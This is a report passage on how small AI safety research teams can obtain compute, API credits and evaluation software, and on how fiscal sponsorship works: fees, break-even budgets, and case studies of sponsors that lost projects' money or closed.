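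A research proposal is under three pages long. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee then matches it to a machine. Dahan and colleagues list five federally supported systems with about 1,360 H100-class chips in total, which safety researchers share with scientists from many other fields. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or about 30 a month across all subjects.

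NAIRR also looks likely to last, because the NSF announced a permanent operations center for it in September 2026. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years.

The British program is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its simplest entry point is the Gateway route, described in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* (updated October 2026) from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. The standard award is 10,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for three months and is worth $30,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A project that uses over 90% of its award can ask once for another 50%. Staff sort applications into three tiers and allocate GPU-hours partly at random within the top two. In the top tier, they give priority to first-time users.

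Under UKRI guidance updated in November 2025, charities and other nonprofits are eligible, but only research organizations can propose fundamental research. A small interpretability charity without that status would have to present its project as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the free compute may make up at most 70% of a small organization's eligible project costs. If the award is valued at $30,000, the charity has to contribute about $12,900, or roughly one month of a researcher's pay. Applicants also have to explain how the project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, which is easier for work on reliable AI products than for work on hypothetical future systems.

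Larger British computing awards are harder for small AI safety organizations to rely on. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five of the largest awards or 160 of the smallest. Its priorities were scientific fields such as fusion energy, materials and medicine, and did not include AI safety. UKRI also offers 20,000 GPU-hours through a separate route, but only to small and medium-sized businesses.

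### Credits from model developers

Developers also give outside researchers free calls to their models. Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors to NAIRR, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* says they contribute credits. In 2025, researchers could also apply to the companies directly. OpenAI offered up to $1,000 in credits and reviewed applications quarterly, and Anthropic ran a program for safety research that reviewed applications monthly.

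A $1,000 grant would cover only one model in one of the ten-model comparisons above. It equals about two days of the compute Anthropic provides to each of its fellows. Small credits are enough for a pilot study, but a team whose main work is testing models needs a larger budget for API calls.

### Evaluation software

Sharing software is easier than sharing GPUs, because one team's use of software doesn't limit another's. An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The tasks depend on the research question, but much of the code around them can be reused. Every team needs to connect to several developers' models, repeat failed calls, keep logs, and stop an AI agent from damaging the computer it works on.

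The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its own system for testing AI models, as free open-source software in May 2024. A user supplies a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Inspect then runs the test, including any agent's commands, which it runs in an isolated environment. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than a hundred ready-made tests from many contributors.

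If it took an engineer three months and $36,000 to write a system comparable to Inspect, ten teams would spend $360,000 building similar systems. If each team instead spent two weeks learning Inspect, the total cost would be about $55,000. The real saving may be smaller, because a team with simple tests could manage with a few hundred lines of its own code.

The best evidence of Inspect's adoption comes from organizations that had already built their own systems. Apollo Research announced in late 2024 that it was moving to Inspect. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had built Vivaria but later advised people starting new projects to use Inspect. Both organizations had specialist engineers and a working alternative, so their decisions are more informative than download counts, which automated installations inflate.

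Sharing software has risks. A mistake in a widely used scorer can distort many teams' results at once, and teams that use the same code won't catch it by comparing their findings. The field also relies on one government institute for most of the maintenance. The code is open, so others could take over, but someone would have to pay them.

### Where sharing breaks down

The most common problem with public compute programs is the wait. A team can rent a GPU within minutes when one is available, but an American research allocation can take more than three months. By then, a question about a newly released model may be much less interesting. UKRI also won't let a project postpone its start after receiving an award, and under the open access call, UKRI can pause access for urgent national needs. Public programs therefore suit a planned series of experiments better than a quick response to events.

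Adapting software to the hardware can cause further delay. Isambard-AI, the larger British system, uses Arm processors. Many Python packages have no prebuilt version for Arm, so users may have to build them from source, according to the *Python* page of the Isambard documentation. Zenith, which entered early service in August 2026 according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, uses AMD GPUs, but much research code is written for Nvidia's. A week of an engineer's time to adapt the code costs about $2,800, nearly a tenth of the value of a Gateway award.

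Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for some teams. NAIRR requires users to make their research products openly available, and it publishes each project leader's name and details of the allocation. These terms are fine for most interpretability work, but not for a team that tests whether models can help build biological weapons or one that has promised a developer to keep an unreleased model secret. The Foresight Institute also considers rented compute a security problem and wants to fund local machines. But a four-person team with its own server has to secure it without a security specialist and take on administration that it would have avoided by using a shared cluster.

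Free credits make a team dependent on a company whose products it is supposed to assess. The company can see the team's calls to its model, decline to renew the credits or withdraw the model. Even if the company never objects to a finding, a team that needs next quarter's credits has a reason to soften its criticism. NAIRR only partly reduces this problem. Its matching committee includes a representative of every provider, so a developer may see a proposal to study its own models. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals from companies only if they request solely government-funded resources. Companies can also pull back, and by January 2026 Amazon, Google and Nvidia had all paused their cloud contributions.

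A team that pays for API calls with grant money owes the developer no financial favor, but the developer still controls access. The ten-model comparison cost $6,250, which a funder could add to a grant without much trouble. Teams that need thousands of GPU-hours have a stronger reason to use public machines, over which the companies whose models they study mostly have no say.

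## Fiscal sponsorship: how it works and what it costs

A fiscal sponsor can take over most of the work of a team's incorporation, payroll and tax return by lending the team its charitable status, usually for a percentage of the team's income. Free compute and open-source software don't reduce this work.

*Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) traces fiscal sponsorship in the United States back to at least 1959. In 1993 the lawyer Gregory Colvin published a guide that sorted these arrangements into lettered models, two of which now dominate. Under Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes legally part of the sponsor. Under Model C, or pre-approved grant sponsorship, the project remains a separate organization and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants.

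AI safety teams mostly want a sponsor so they can accept grants before the IRS has approved a charity of their own. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that individual donors direct) often require their grants to go to a public charity.

### A grant's route from foundation to project

Suppose a foundation awards $500,000 to a four-person interpretability team. The fees below are assumptions, 10% under Model A and 7% under Model C.

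| Step | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation pays $500,000 | The sponsor owns it | The sponsor owns it |
| The sponsor takes its fee | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| The rest becomes available | The sponsor holds $450,000 for the project and still owns it | The sponsor grants $465,000 to the project, which then owns it |
| The team hires researchers | The sponsor employs them | The project employs them |
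| The team rents GPUs or an office | The sponsor signs the contract | The project signs the contract |
| An employee or supplier sues | The sponsor is liable | The project is liable |
| The year ends | The sponsor's accounts and tax return cover the project | The project keeps its own accounts and reports its spending to the sponsor |

In both models, the sponsor has to control the money when it arrives, because the foundation is legally giving to the sponsor, not the team. Sponsors also have good reason to ask for receipts. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a sponsor that supervises a project poorly can lose its own tax exemption if the project spends money on something that isn't charitable.

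Under Model A, the founders sign an agreement with the sponsor, become its employees, and run what is legally one of its programs. The sponsor records the grant as restricted funds, which can add up to large sums. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities had $15.1 million in net assets, of which $10.4 million was donor-restricted, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025).

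The team still chooses its research and usually its colleagues. But the sponsor issues employment contracts, approves invoices and signs contracts with cloud companies, which can slow things down. The sponsor's board can also legally change the project's direction, though most sponsors promise not to do so without cause. Rethink Priorities tells applicants that founders keep their autonomy and decision-making authority, provided they follow its employment practices, including rules on harassment and conflicts of interest.

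A sponsored project's autonomy comes from its agreement with the sponsor and from custom, not from ownership. About three-quarters of the sponsors that Petkeviciute and colleagues surveyed gave projects no part in the sponsor's governance. A founder who disagrees with the sponsor's board can't outvote it, but can normally leave under the terms of the agreement.

Under Model A, the sponsor is also responsible for the project's debts and disputes, which protects the founders. But the project's money belongs to the sponsor, so the project could lose funds if the sponsor gets into financial trouble.

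A sponsor that is a 501(c)(3) charity may not support candidates for office and may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and the lobbying limit applies to the whole legal entity. Ashgro tells applicants that it can support nonpartisan policy research but can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation. A group that mainly wants to get bills passed may therefore find few willing sponsors.

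Model C leaves much more of the administration to the team. The project needs its own bank account, payroll, insurance and contracts. It generally also needs its own legal entity, since otherwise its founders would have to sign contracts and accept liability personally. The sponsor provides access to charitable money and checks how the project uses it. Some sponsors only reimburse expenses the project has already paid, which is hard on a team with no reserves. A team with a four-person payroll of $48,000 a month would have to find that sum first and then claim it back.

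Model C is therefore most useful as a temporary arrangement for a team that has already incorporated and applied to the IRS for tax-exempt status. The team can receive its first grant through a sponsor, pay the fee on that grant alone, and take later grants directly once the IRS approves its application. A team that wants to avoid administration altogether needs Model A.

### What sponsors charge and whether it covers their costs

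The best figures on fees come from the survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues at Social Impact Commons, a nonprofit that supports fiscal sponsors. Between November 2022 and March 2023, they and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors emailed a questionnaire to 696 American nonprofits that they knew or believed to be sponsors, and 100 (14%) replied.

More than half of the sponsors charged a fixed percentage of a project's revenue. Those offering only Model A charged 8% to 12%, and those offering only Model C charged 6% to 8%, though each range comes from just 17 or 18 sponsors. Eleven sponsors mentioned flat fees of $30,000 to $666,000 a year. Northeastern University School of Law gives wider ranges of 10% to 15% for Model A and 4% to 9% for Model C. It also warns that some sponsors charge on all revenue and others only on donations, and that some add set-up or card-processing fees.

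The survey's stated margin of error of plus or minus nine percentage points would hold only if the respondents were like a random sample. Sponsors with tidy records and spare time were probably more likely to answer. A single organization also accounted for 4,952 of the 12,184 projects, which skews the totals.

Demand for fiscal sponsorship exceeded supply. The sponsors took on 1,944 new projects in a year and turned away 897, or nearly one for every two they accepted. More than a quarter of the sponsors had temporarily stopped taking new projects, and most of those cited a lack of capacity. The number of good projects left without a sponsor must be lower than 897, because some were presumably unsuitable and a project that applied to three sponsors could be counted three times.

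Many sponsors also charge too little to cover their costs. Overall, 78% said they recovered most or all of their costs. Among the 67 sponsors that spent less than $10 million a year, the report gives the share that did not recover their full costs as 48% (32 sponsors) in one place and 54% (36 sponsors) in another. Only 22 sponsors in the whole sample said they recovered few or none of their costs or were unsure, so at least ten small sponsors must have recovered most of their costs but not all. Nearly half of all sponsors did not track what their services cost or were unsure, so some of these answers are guesses.

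A sponsor that loses money on each project has to raise grants for itself, increase its fees or limit its intake. A very low fee is therefore less attractive than it looks, especially for a team that expects to stay for several years.

Few recent figures are available. The same bodies and the Fiscal Sponsor Hub ran a ten-minute national questionnaire, Social Impact Commons' *Fiscal Sponsorship State of the Field Survey Spring/Summer 2025* (2025), mainly to support fundraising and advocacy for sponsors under political pressure. The *Maine Fiscal Sponsorship Landscape Analysis* (2025) covers only one state. Demand has probably not fallen, since Falk and Martin's *Preserving the Mission* cites a 2026 survey in which 7% of nonprofits were considering entering a sponsorship.

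### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

An AI safety team can use a general fiscal sponsor or one of several smaller sponsors that specialize in AI safety or catastrophic risks. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, lists Rethink Priorities, Ashgro, SparkWell and Beacon, along with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which mainly serves university groups. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, also acts as a sponsor.

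| Sponsor | Fee | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | New teams that want hiring, visas and events handled too |
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | Small or temporary AI safety projects |
| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised or received (when announced) | Projects that plan to become independent within two years |

Ashgro generally uses Model A and hires the project lead as its employee. Its fee depends on the project's size, number of employees and complexity. It handles accounting, legal and tax compliance, and gives project leads an online portal that shows their remaining funding. Only 30% of the sponsors in the 2023 survey offered direct access to a project's finances. Ashgro is an American charity but works with projects in most countries. Its examples of a good fit are an independent technical researcher with a grant and a new five-person group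 working on AI policy.

SparkWell is a program of Anti Entropy, an American charity. Projects join for 6, 12 or 24 months and work through steps toward forming their own entity, with a mentor and help developing their operations. In the meantime, they can hire staff and receive tax-exempt grants. AI Safety Brazil, which works on AI governance there, was among the first projects and chose the 24-month track. SparkWell buys its bookkeeping from Impact Ops, an agency, so sponsored projects share a bookkeeping provider with each other and with the agency's other nonprofit clients. A grant from EA Funds, a grantmaker in effective altruism, helped pay to develop the program's resources.

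Convergence Analysis hosts a handful of outside teams alongside its own research on AI safety and governance. It receives and holds their funds, provides contracts, pays salaries and expenses, and files the returns. Its past and present projects include Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense, so it isn't limited to AI. Beacon offers fiscal sponsorship and administrative support to researchers working to prevent catastrophic risks, and promises to shield them from bureaucracy.

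The fees in the table cover different services. A solo researcher with one grant needs a payslip and a tax return, and would waste money on a sponsor that also runs recruitment rounds. A team about to hire five people in three countries could easily spend more on recruiters, immigration lawyers and employers of record than it would save by choosing a cheaper sponsor.

### Rethink Priorities' record

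Rethink Priorities has published the most about its work as a sponsor. It launched its Special Projects program in July 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists services including accounting, payroll, contracts, budgets, visa applications, hiring rounds, grant applications, donor management and event planning. Rethink Priorities can employ staff directly in the United States and through a subsidiary it set up in 2023 in Britain. It uses an employer of record in many other countries.

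The table combines its tax filings and its own totals. Figures for 2025 are mostly the difference between the total and the earlier years.

| | July 2022 to end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams expressing interest | 71 | 42 | 82 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 12 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Projects' direct costs | $5.1 million (2023 only) | $6.4 million | At most $8.2 million | $19.7 million |
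| Visa applications | 20 | 6 | At least 6 | 32 successful |

The first column comes from Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces text from the 2023 tax filing, and the second from Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). The count of nine projects for 2025 comes from Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025). Many projects ran for more than one year, so the yearly counts add up to more than 15.

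By the end of 2025, the program had brought 114 people onto its projects' staff. Rethink Priorities says it recruited 42 of them itself, but that figure is probably out of date. The same number appears in the 2023 filing, and since then total staff taken on had risen from 71 to 114 and completed hiring rounds from 7 to 16.

The program is hard to get into. It has accepted fifteen projects and received 195 expressions of interest, a ratio of about one in thirteen, and a few of the fifteen may not have come through the form. Not every expression of interest is a serious application, but a founder still can't count on buying a place when they need one.

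Five full-time staff ran the program in 2023. Four ran it for much of 2024, according to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, and the projects they served employed 39 people at the end of that year, or about ten for each operations specialist. In the earlier budget for a hypothetical four-person nonprofit, administration took 40% of one founder's time in the first year, which is also one full-time job for every ten people.

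The comparison is rough, since the sponsor's four staff also arranged nine events that year and could call on Rethink Priorities' central finance and personnel teams. Still, it suggests that a full-service sponsor doesn't save many hours of work. Most of the gain comes from having specialists do the work instead of researchers, and from having a legal entity, policies and payroll ready on the first day.

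It also helps explain the fee. If every project had paid 14% of its direct costs in 2024, the program would have received about $900,000. Four staff at the $144,000 a year assumed earlier would cost $576,000, leaving about $320,000 for a share of the sponsor's finance department, insurance and legal advice. The program covers its costs from fees, unlike many small sponsors in the 2023 survey.

Sponsorship has become a large part of what Rethink Priorities does. In its 2024 filing, the program accounts for $9.7 million of the organization's $20.4 million in expenses. The $9.7 million includes $3.1 million in grants to other organizations. The remaining $6.6 million is close to the $6.4 million that Rethink Priorities reports as the projects' direct costs.

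Rethink Priorities' best-known sponsored projects are Epoch (now Epoch AI) and Apollo Research. Both were on its lists in 2023 and 2024, and Apollo was still there in 2025. It now describes both as former projects. A group can therefore start under a sponsor and grow into a substantial independent organization, although two successes aren't enough to conclude that sponsorship caused the growth.

### QURI: a charity that chose a sponsor

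Most teams go to a sponsor because they lack charitable status, but the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) already had it when it became a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities in 2023. Ozzie Gooen started QURI in 2019 to build forecasting tools and do related research.

According to QURI's *About*, QURI kept its own 501(c)(3) for its key assets and used its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, for operations and employment. Gooen had not wanted to hire anyone, even part-time, to run operations. The sponsor provided a contact who knew the work, and it would find a replacement if that person left. Gooen also valued the oversight, expecting Rethink Priorities to object if QURI handled its finances badly.

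QURI's choice to use a sponsor is better evidence than most cases for the value of a shared back office, because the team could have continued without one and gained no legal status from it. However, a sponsor's fee doesn't replace all of a team's overhead if the team keeps its own charity. QURI's charity had a board and still needed a tax return.

In 2026 Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* explains that QURI has no full-time employees, but its main software will keep running. QURI has committed funding for at least four years of basic upkeep, including legal work and bookkeeping. The reasons for the change were limited compute budgets, a belief that very advanced AI may arrive soon, and the prospect of doing more good at DeepMind. The sponsor had saved QURI from having to hire someone for operations, but it couldn't supply compute or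 a larger research budget.

### The budget at which a sponsor stops being cheaper

A sponsor's percentage fee grows with a project's income, unlike the fixed costs of running an independent organization. Sponsorship should therefore be cheaper for a small project and more expensive for a large one. The break-even income is easy to calculate.

Let *F* be the yearly cost of running one's own back office, including staff time. Let *r* be the part of that cost that remains under a sponsor, and *f* the sponsor's fee as a share of the yearly budget *R*. Independence costs *F*. Sponsorship costs *r* + *fR*. Setting the two equal gives

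*R* = (*F* − *r*) / *f*

Below that budget the sponsor is cheaper, and above it the team's own back office is.

This example assumes that *F* is $110,000, which is roughly the sum of the $81,000 of nearly fixed first-year costs in the four-person budget, $12,000 for an audit, and $17,600 for the founders' time on two recruitment rounds. It also assumes that *r* is $30,000, because someone on the team still has to approve expenses, write grant reports, interview candidates and answer the sponsor's questions. At $80 an hour, $30,000 pays for about eight hours of this work a week. The difference, *F* − *r*, is $80,000, so at a fee of 8% the break-even budget is $80,000 divided by 0.08, or $1 million.

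An earlier start adds to the first-year saving. If a sponsor lets a team begin four months sooner, and each month is worth $10,000, the gain is $40,000. The assumed $10,000 is well below the two founders' monthly cost of $24,000 because a delay postpones the spending as well as the research.

| Fee | Break-even budget | First-year break-even with a $40,000 gain from starting earlier |
|---|---|---|
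| 5% | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| 8% | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 12% | $667,000 | $1 million |
| 14% | $571,000 | $857,000 |

The four-person nonprofit had a first-year budget of about $590,000. With a sponsor charging 8%, it would save roughly $33,000, not counting the benefit of starting earlier. At 14%, it would lose about $3,000, so the decision would depend on how soon it wanted to begin and how much it valued the extra services.

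The value of an earlier start is the least reliable number here, and most of the evidence for it is praise that sponsors publish. Apollo Research's chief operating officer told Rethink Priorities that its program had let Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have alone. Epoch's director credited the program with freeing "hundreds of hours" of work. That figure is plausible, since the imaginary nonprofit's founders spent 730 hours on administration in their first year. But Rethink Priorities chose which testimonials to publish, and they come from projects that it accepted and that stayed long enough to benefit. The page includes nothing from teams that it turned away or that found its procedures slow.

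Sponsorship's cost advantage also shrinks after the first year. With incorporation, policies and other set-up complete, and only one recruitment round, the nonprofit's own back office would cost about $77,000. If *r* stays at $30,000, the break-even budget at an 8% fee falls to about $590,000. The nonprofit's second-year budget is $638,000, so a sponsor would cost it about $4,000 a year more than independence. However, a team that started under a sponsor would have to spend about $25,000 on set-up to leave, and would need more than six years to recover that. A team of four that is content with its sponsor therefore has little financial reason to leave unless it expects to grow.

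Model C rarely saves a team money overall, because the team still handles almost all of its own administration. If it saved $10,000 a year and the fee were 7%, the fee would exceed the savings on any budget above $143,000. A team with a larger budget that chooses Model C is paying for earlier access to grants.

A sponsor's fee can be especially poor value for a team with a large compute budget. Compute for four researchers, estimated earlier at $720,000 a year from Anthropic's fellowship, would raise the nonprofit's budget to about $1.3 million. An 8% fee on the compute money alone would be $57,600, although paying a monthly cloud bill takes very little of a sponsor's time. Such a team should ask for a lower rate on compute, or ask the funder to buy it directly. Free GPU-hours from a public program bring no money into the sponsor's accounts, so a percentage fee on revenue wouldn't normally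 apply to them.

A sponsor's fee can also use up a small grant's overhead allowance. A funder that caps overhead, as the Foresight Institute did at 10%, may count the fee toward the cap. On a $100,000 grant, a 14% fee would be $14,000, which is $4,000 over the cap. Ashgro's highest usual rate, 10%, would use the full $10,000 and leave nothing for the project's other overhead, such as desk space.

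## When a fiscal sponsor fails or closes

The break-even budget leaves out the risk that the sponsor runs out of money. Because a Model A sponsor holds its projects' money, a team can raise $500,000, spend none of it, and still be unable to pay its staff.

### How a project loses money it raised

A sponsor often keeps many projects' money in a single account and tracks each project's share in its books. Suppose ten projects have $100,000 each in such an account, and new grants replace whatever they spend. The sponsor's fees fall $60,000 a year short of its costs, and it lets a few other projects overspend by a total of $40,000 a year. It covers both from the shared account and never puts the money back.

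| | Total on the ten projects' statements | Cash in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| After 1 year | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| After 3 years | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| After 5 years | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

The projects may not notice the shortfall for years, because they rarely want all their money at once. After five years, though, the sponsor can repay only five of the ten projects in full, so the last five to leave would get nothing.

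A yearly deficit like this is plausible. About half of the smaller sponsors in the 2023 survey did not recover their full costs, and Petkeviciute and colleagues also found that sponsors were less liquid than the projects whose money they held. Some government grants add to the strain because they only reimburse expenses, so the sponsor has to cover the bills until the money arrives.

A Model C project is less exposed, since it keeps whatever the sponsor has already passed on.

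### What a Model A project can claim

Unlike a customer of a failed bank, who can claim a balance, a Model A project normally can't sue its sponsor, because it is legally part of it. Staff can claim unpaid wages and suppliers unpaid bills, but the sponsor doesn't owe the team the unspent research budget as a debt.

Gregory Colvin, who devised the lettered models of fiscal sponsorship, wrote for the law firm Adler & Colvin (2012) that each project's fund belongs to the sponsor but is subject to a charitable trust, so the sponsor may not spend it on another project's expenses or its own overhead. If it does, the state attorney general can intervene.

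A bankrupt charity's assets generally go to its creditors, according to the legal scholar Evelyn Brody, but courts try to identify restricted gifts that should be preserved. The law firm Morris James says courts generally protect gifts for a specific charitable purpose from creditors. In June 2025, for example, a court barred the Catholic Diocese of Buffalo from using the proceeds of a seminary sale for a bankruptcy settlement because donors had given the funds for permanent seminary use (summarized in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Diocese of Buffalo, In re* (2025)).

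This protection is much weaker once a sponsor has mixed the money with its own. Nonprofit Issues' *Diocese's Pooled Investment Fund Available to Creditors in Bankruptcy* describes a case in which a court accepted that a diocese held its affiliates' investments in trust, but the affiliates still had to identify and trace their money within the pool. A project can't do this if its sponsor has already spent the cash.

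Legal action can recover part of a loss, but slowly. California's attorney general alleged that ZeroDivide, a San Francisco charity, had spent about $606,000 of restricted donations on other programs and on staff who did not work on the funded ones. ZeroDivide stopped operating in 2016. The 2022 settlement included $326,008 in damages, or 54% of the amount allegedly misspent, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* (2022). A research team with two months of payroll in reserve would run out of money long before a settlement that took six years.

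### The Federation of Neighborhood Centers

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers (FNC), a century-old social services charity in Philadelphia, also sponsored community groups and kept 10% of their grants. Its revenue grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and its bookkeeping did not keep up. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* reports that FNC did not always collect receipts, let groups draw checks for money they did not have, and gave out inaccurate balance statements. Over several years it repeatedly used one group's money to pay for another.

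FNC also borrowed project money for its own expenses, according to *Why Are So Many Philadelphia Nonprofits Falling Apart?* (Vargas, 2026). In 2023, Zarinah Lomax, who ran an arts group for the families of murder victims, noticed that her statements showed more money than she thought she had. When she asked whether there was a mistake, FNC told her everything was fine. Other groups found that money was missing or that staff hadn't been paid.

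In August 2025, FNC's board president took over as chief executive and froze outgoing payments to work out what FNC owed. Lil' Filmmakers, a youth media group, believed it had $170,000 when FNC failed to run its payroll that month. FNC closed the sponsorship program on December 31.

The losses became clearer in 2026. Social Impact Commons, which had co-run the 2023 survey, reviewed FNC's books and found that it had lost $426,081 belonging to 24 groups, an average of about $17,800 each. WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'* reports that a campaign by former projects counts 62 groups and $719,812 in losses. The review's figure covers only active clients, which may explain much of the gap.

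The new chief executive said FNC had about 50 groups on its rolls, some of them inactive, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations* (2026) reports that the reviewers counted 104 projects. Of these, 34 had moved to new sponsors or become independent, 39 had closed or were defunct, and 31 were still active but had not moved. Some of the 39 may have stopped work before the collapse, but Vargas wrote in December 2026 that FNC's decision to close the program led dozens of community nonprofits to shut down. These included Ones Up, a job program for young people with a budget of roughly $800,000.

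The chief executive denied any embezzlement, and Social Impact Commons saw no sign of bad intent. Poor record-keeping and a habit of covering overdrafts were enough to cause the loss.

FNC proposed a relief fund that would pay groups according to their losses. Donors would finance the fund and a third party would run it. About 30 former projects objected. They wanted relief for every group the collapse had harmed, including those that had lost no money, and disliked a clause that would stop recipients from criticizing FNC. Donors were waiting for the two sides to agree, so the dispute delayed the only likely source of repayment.

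### The International Humanities Center and later cases

The International Humanities Center, a California sponsor of more than 200 mostly activist groups, had collapsed in a similar way over the winter of 2011–12. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) gives the fullest account.

| | Federation of Neighborhood Centers | International Humanities Center |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue growth | $0.8 million (2019) to $4.8 million (2023) | $0.6 million (2003) to $5.3 million (2007) |
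| Listed losses | $426,081 among 24 groups | Over $890,000 among 45 groups |
| Source of the figure | Outside review | Projects' own spreadsheet |

One project, the Afghan Women's Mission, accounted for $404,967 of the center's listed losses. Many other projects did not know how much they had lost because they had no reliable record of how much donors had given the center for them.

The center's accounts had shown signs of trouble for years. Its unrestricted net assets (what it owned free of donors' restrictions, minus its debts) fell from about -$300,000 at the start of 2008 to -$614,000 at the end of that year. At the end of 2009, it had $456,000 in cash and savings and $1.55 million in restricted funds, or about 29 cents for each restricted dollar. Pledges or other assets may have covered some of the difference.

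The cause is less certain than in Philadelphia. The recession reduced the center's income, and its director also blamed a long IRS audit. Projects circulated an unconfirmed report that the center had lost a large sum to an investment fraud.

A larger failure came in 2025, when leaders of the San Francisco Parks Alliance, which sponsored about 80 community groups, admitted to spending at least $3.8 million in restricted funds on operating costs, according to KQED. The groups estimated their losses at about $1.7 million. The alliance formally employed staff at a few of the groups, and those people lost their jobs in June (KQED's *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance to Testify on Misuse of Millions*). The former chief executive and treasurer told a city hearing that they had not known about the misuse (48 Hills' *Parks Alliance leaders accept no responsibility for the group's scandal and collapse*,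 2025).

Failures like these are rare. Colvin mentions one more, a documentary film sponsor that collapsed in 1997. Five failures in almost thirty years, among several hundred sponsors, would mean a yearly risk per sponsor far below 1%, though the true figure is higher because small losses are seldom reported. At an assumed risk of 0.5% a year, a project with $500,000 at its sponsor has an expected loss of at most $2,500 a year, while an 8% fee on the same sum is $40,000. The risk is therefore a weak argument against sponsorship, but it justifies spending a few hours checking a sponsor, because one such loss could end a small organization.

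### Financial controls at other sponsors

Many sponsors lack at least one control that would make such a loss easier to spot. In the 2023 survey, 76% of sponsors consistently tracked project spending separately from their own core costs, and 73% gave projects reports comparing spending with the budget. Only 35% let projects see their financial records directly, according to the survey's summary.

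These figures come only from sponsors that chose to reply, so controls across the field may be worse. Separate tracking also doesn't guarantee that the cash is there. In the ten-project example, the sponsor could record every project's spending correctly and still have only half the money.

No AI safety sponsor is publicly known to have lost project money. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are few such sponsors and most are young. Rethink Priorities launched its program in 2022, and the International Humanities Center operated for about eight years before it failed. The sums at risk are also larger in AI safety. The average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, about $550,000, is more than the total loss reviewers found in Philadelphia.

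### Closure for lack of funding

A sponsor can close without losing any project's money. AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, acted as a fiscal sponsor and offered coaching, a newsletter and an online community for people entering the field. It ran out of money for its own work while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker. The charity's founder, JJ Hepburn, learned only after announcing the closure that the fund was also short of money. A donor who could have paid for a full year had held back, assuming the fund's silence meant it had doubts about the charity.

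Hepburn, who was also burned out, paused the organization indefinitely. The legal charity stayed open and kept supporting several other projects, which Hepburn said the pause should not affect. Hepburn's next venture was Ashgro.

Unlike the sponsor in Philadelphia, AI Safety Support did not use its projects' money to keep going when its own ran out. A project whose sponsor closes properly still has to find a new sponsor, move its staff to a new employer and ask funders to agree to the transfer. That may take months, but the project keeps its grants. Effective Ventures, a much larger sponsor, has also planned its closure.

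A fiscal sponsor needs a reserve to close in an orderly way, because it has to pay someone to transfer projects after its fees stop. AI safety sponsors have a particular reason to keep a reserve, because their projects depend on the same few funders. A bad year for one large funder could reduce many projects' income and the sponsor's fees at once.

### Checks a project can make

The sponsor's audited accounts and latest Form 990 are the easiest place to start. Colvin advises checking whether the balance sheet shows both negative unrestricted net assets and total assets smaller than the restricted funds, which can mean the sponsor has spent project money. The International Humanities Center's unrestricted net assets were already negative in 2008, and Colvin says its projects could have left in 2009. Rethink Priorities passed this test at the end of 2024, when its net assets exceeded its restricted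 funds by $4.7 million.

An annual return can appear almost two years after the trouble begins, so a project should also ask for a recent balance sheet. In Philadelphia, an auditor who sampled payments would probably have found the missing receipts and overdrawn projects. A Nonprofit Quarterly article suggests that the International Humanities Center did not have the yearly audit that California required, although the article also mentions auditors' findings. If a sponsor of that size can't produce an audit, it is a poor choice whatever its balance sheet shows.

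Segregating funds would have prevented more of the damage. If a sponsor keeps all project money in an account separate from its own, it can't pay its rent from grants unnoticed. A separate account would have exposed the Parks Alliance, whose board minutes from April 2025 record "restricted funds not held in restricted accounts," according to Mission Local (2025). But a single account for all projects would not have stopped FNC from covering one project's overdraft with another's money. Preventing that requires a separate account for each project, or a firm rule that no project may spend more than it has. The rule can hurt a project waiting for a late grant, but it protects all the others.

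Monthly statements are useful only if the project compares them with its own records. Lil' Filmmakers received one every month and still lost access to its money. Lomax noticed that her figures were wrong, and could then have asked for the bank balance and a list of transactions. A team with five grants can keep its own list of receipts and payments in an hour or two a month. Such a list would at least have told projects at the International Humanities Center how much to claim, provided the center had reported each donation when it arrived.

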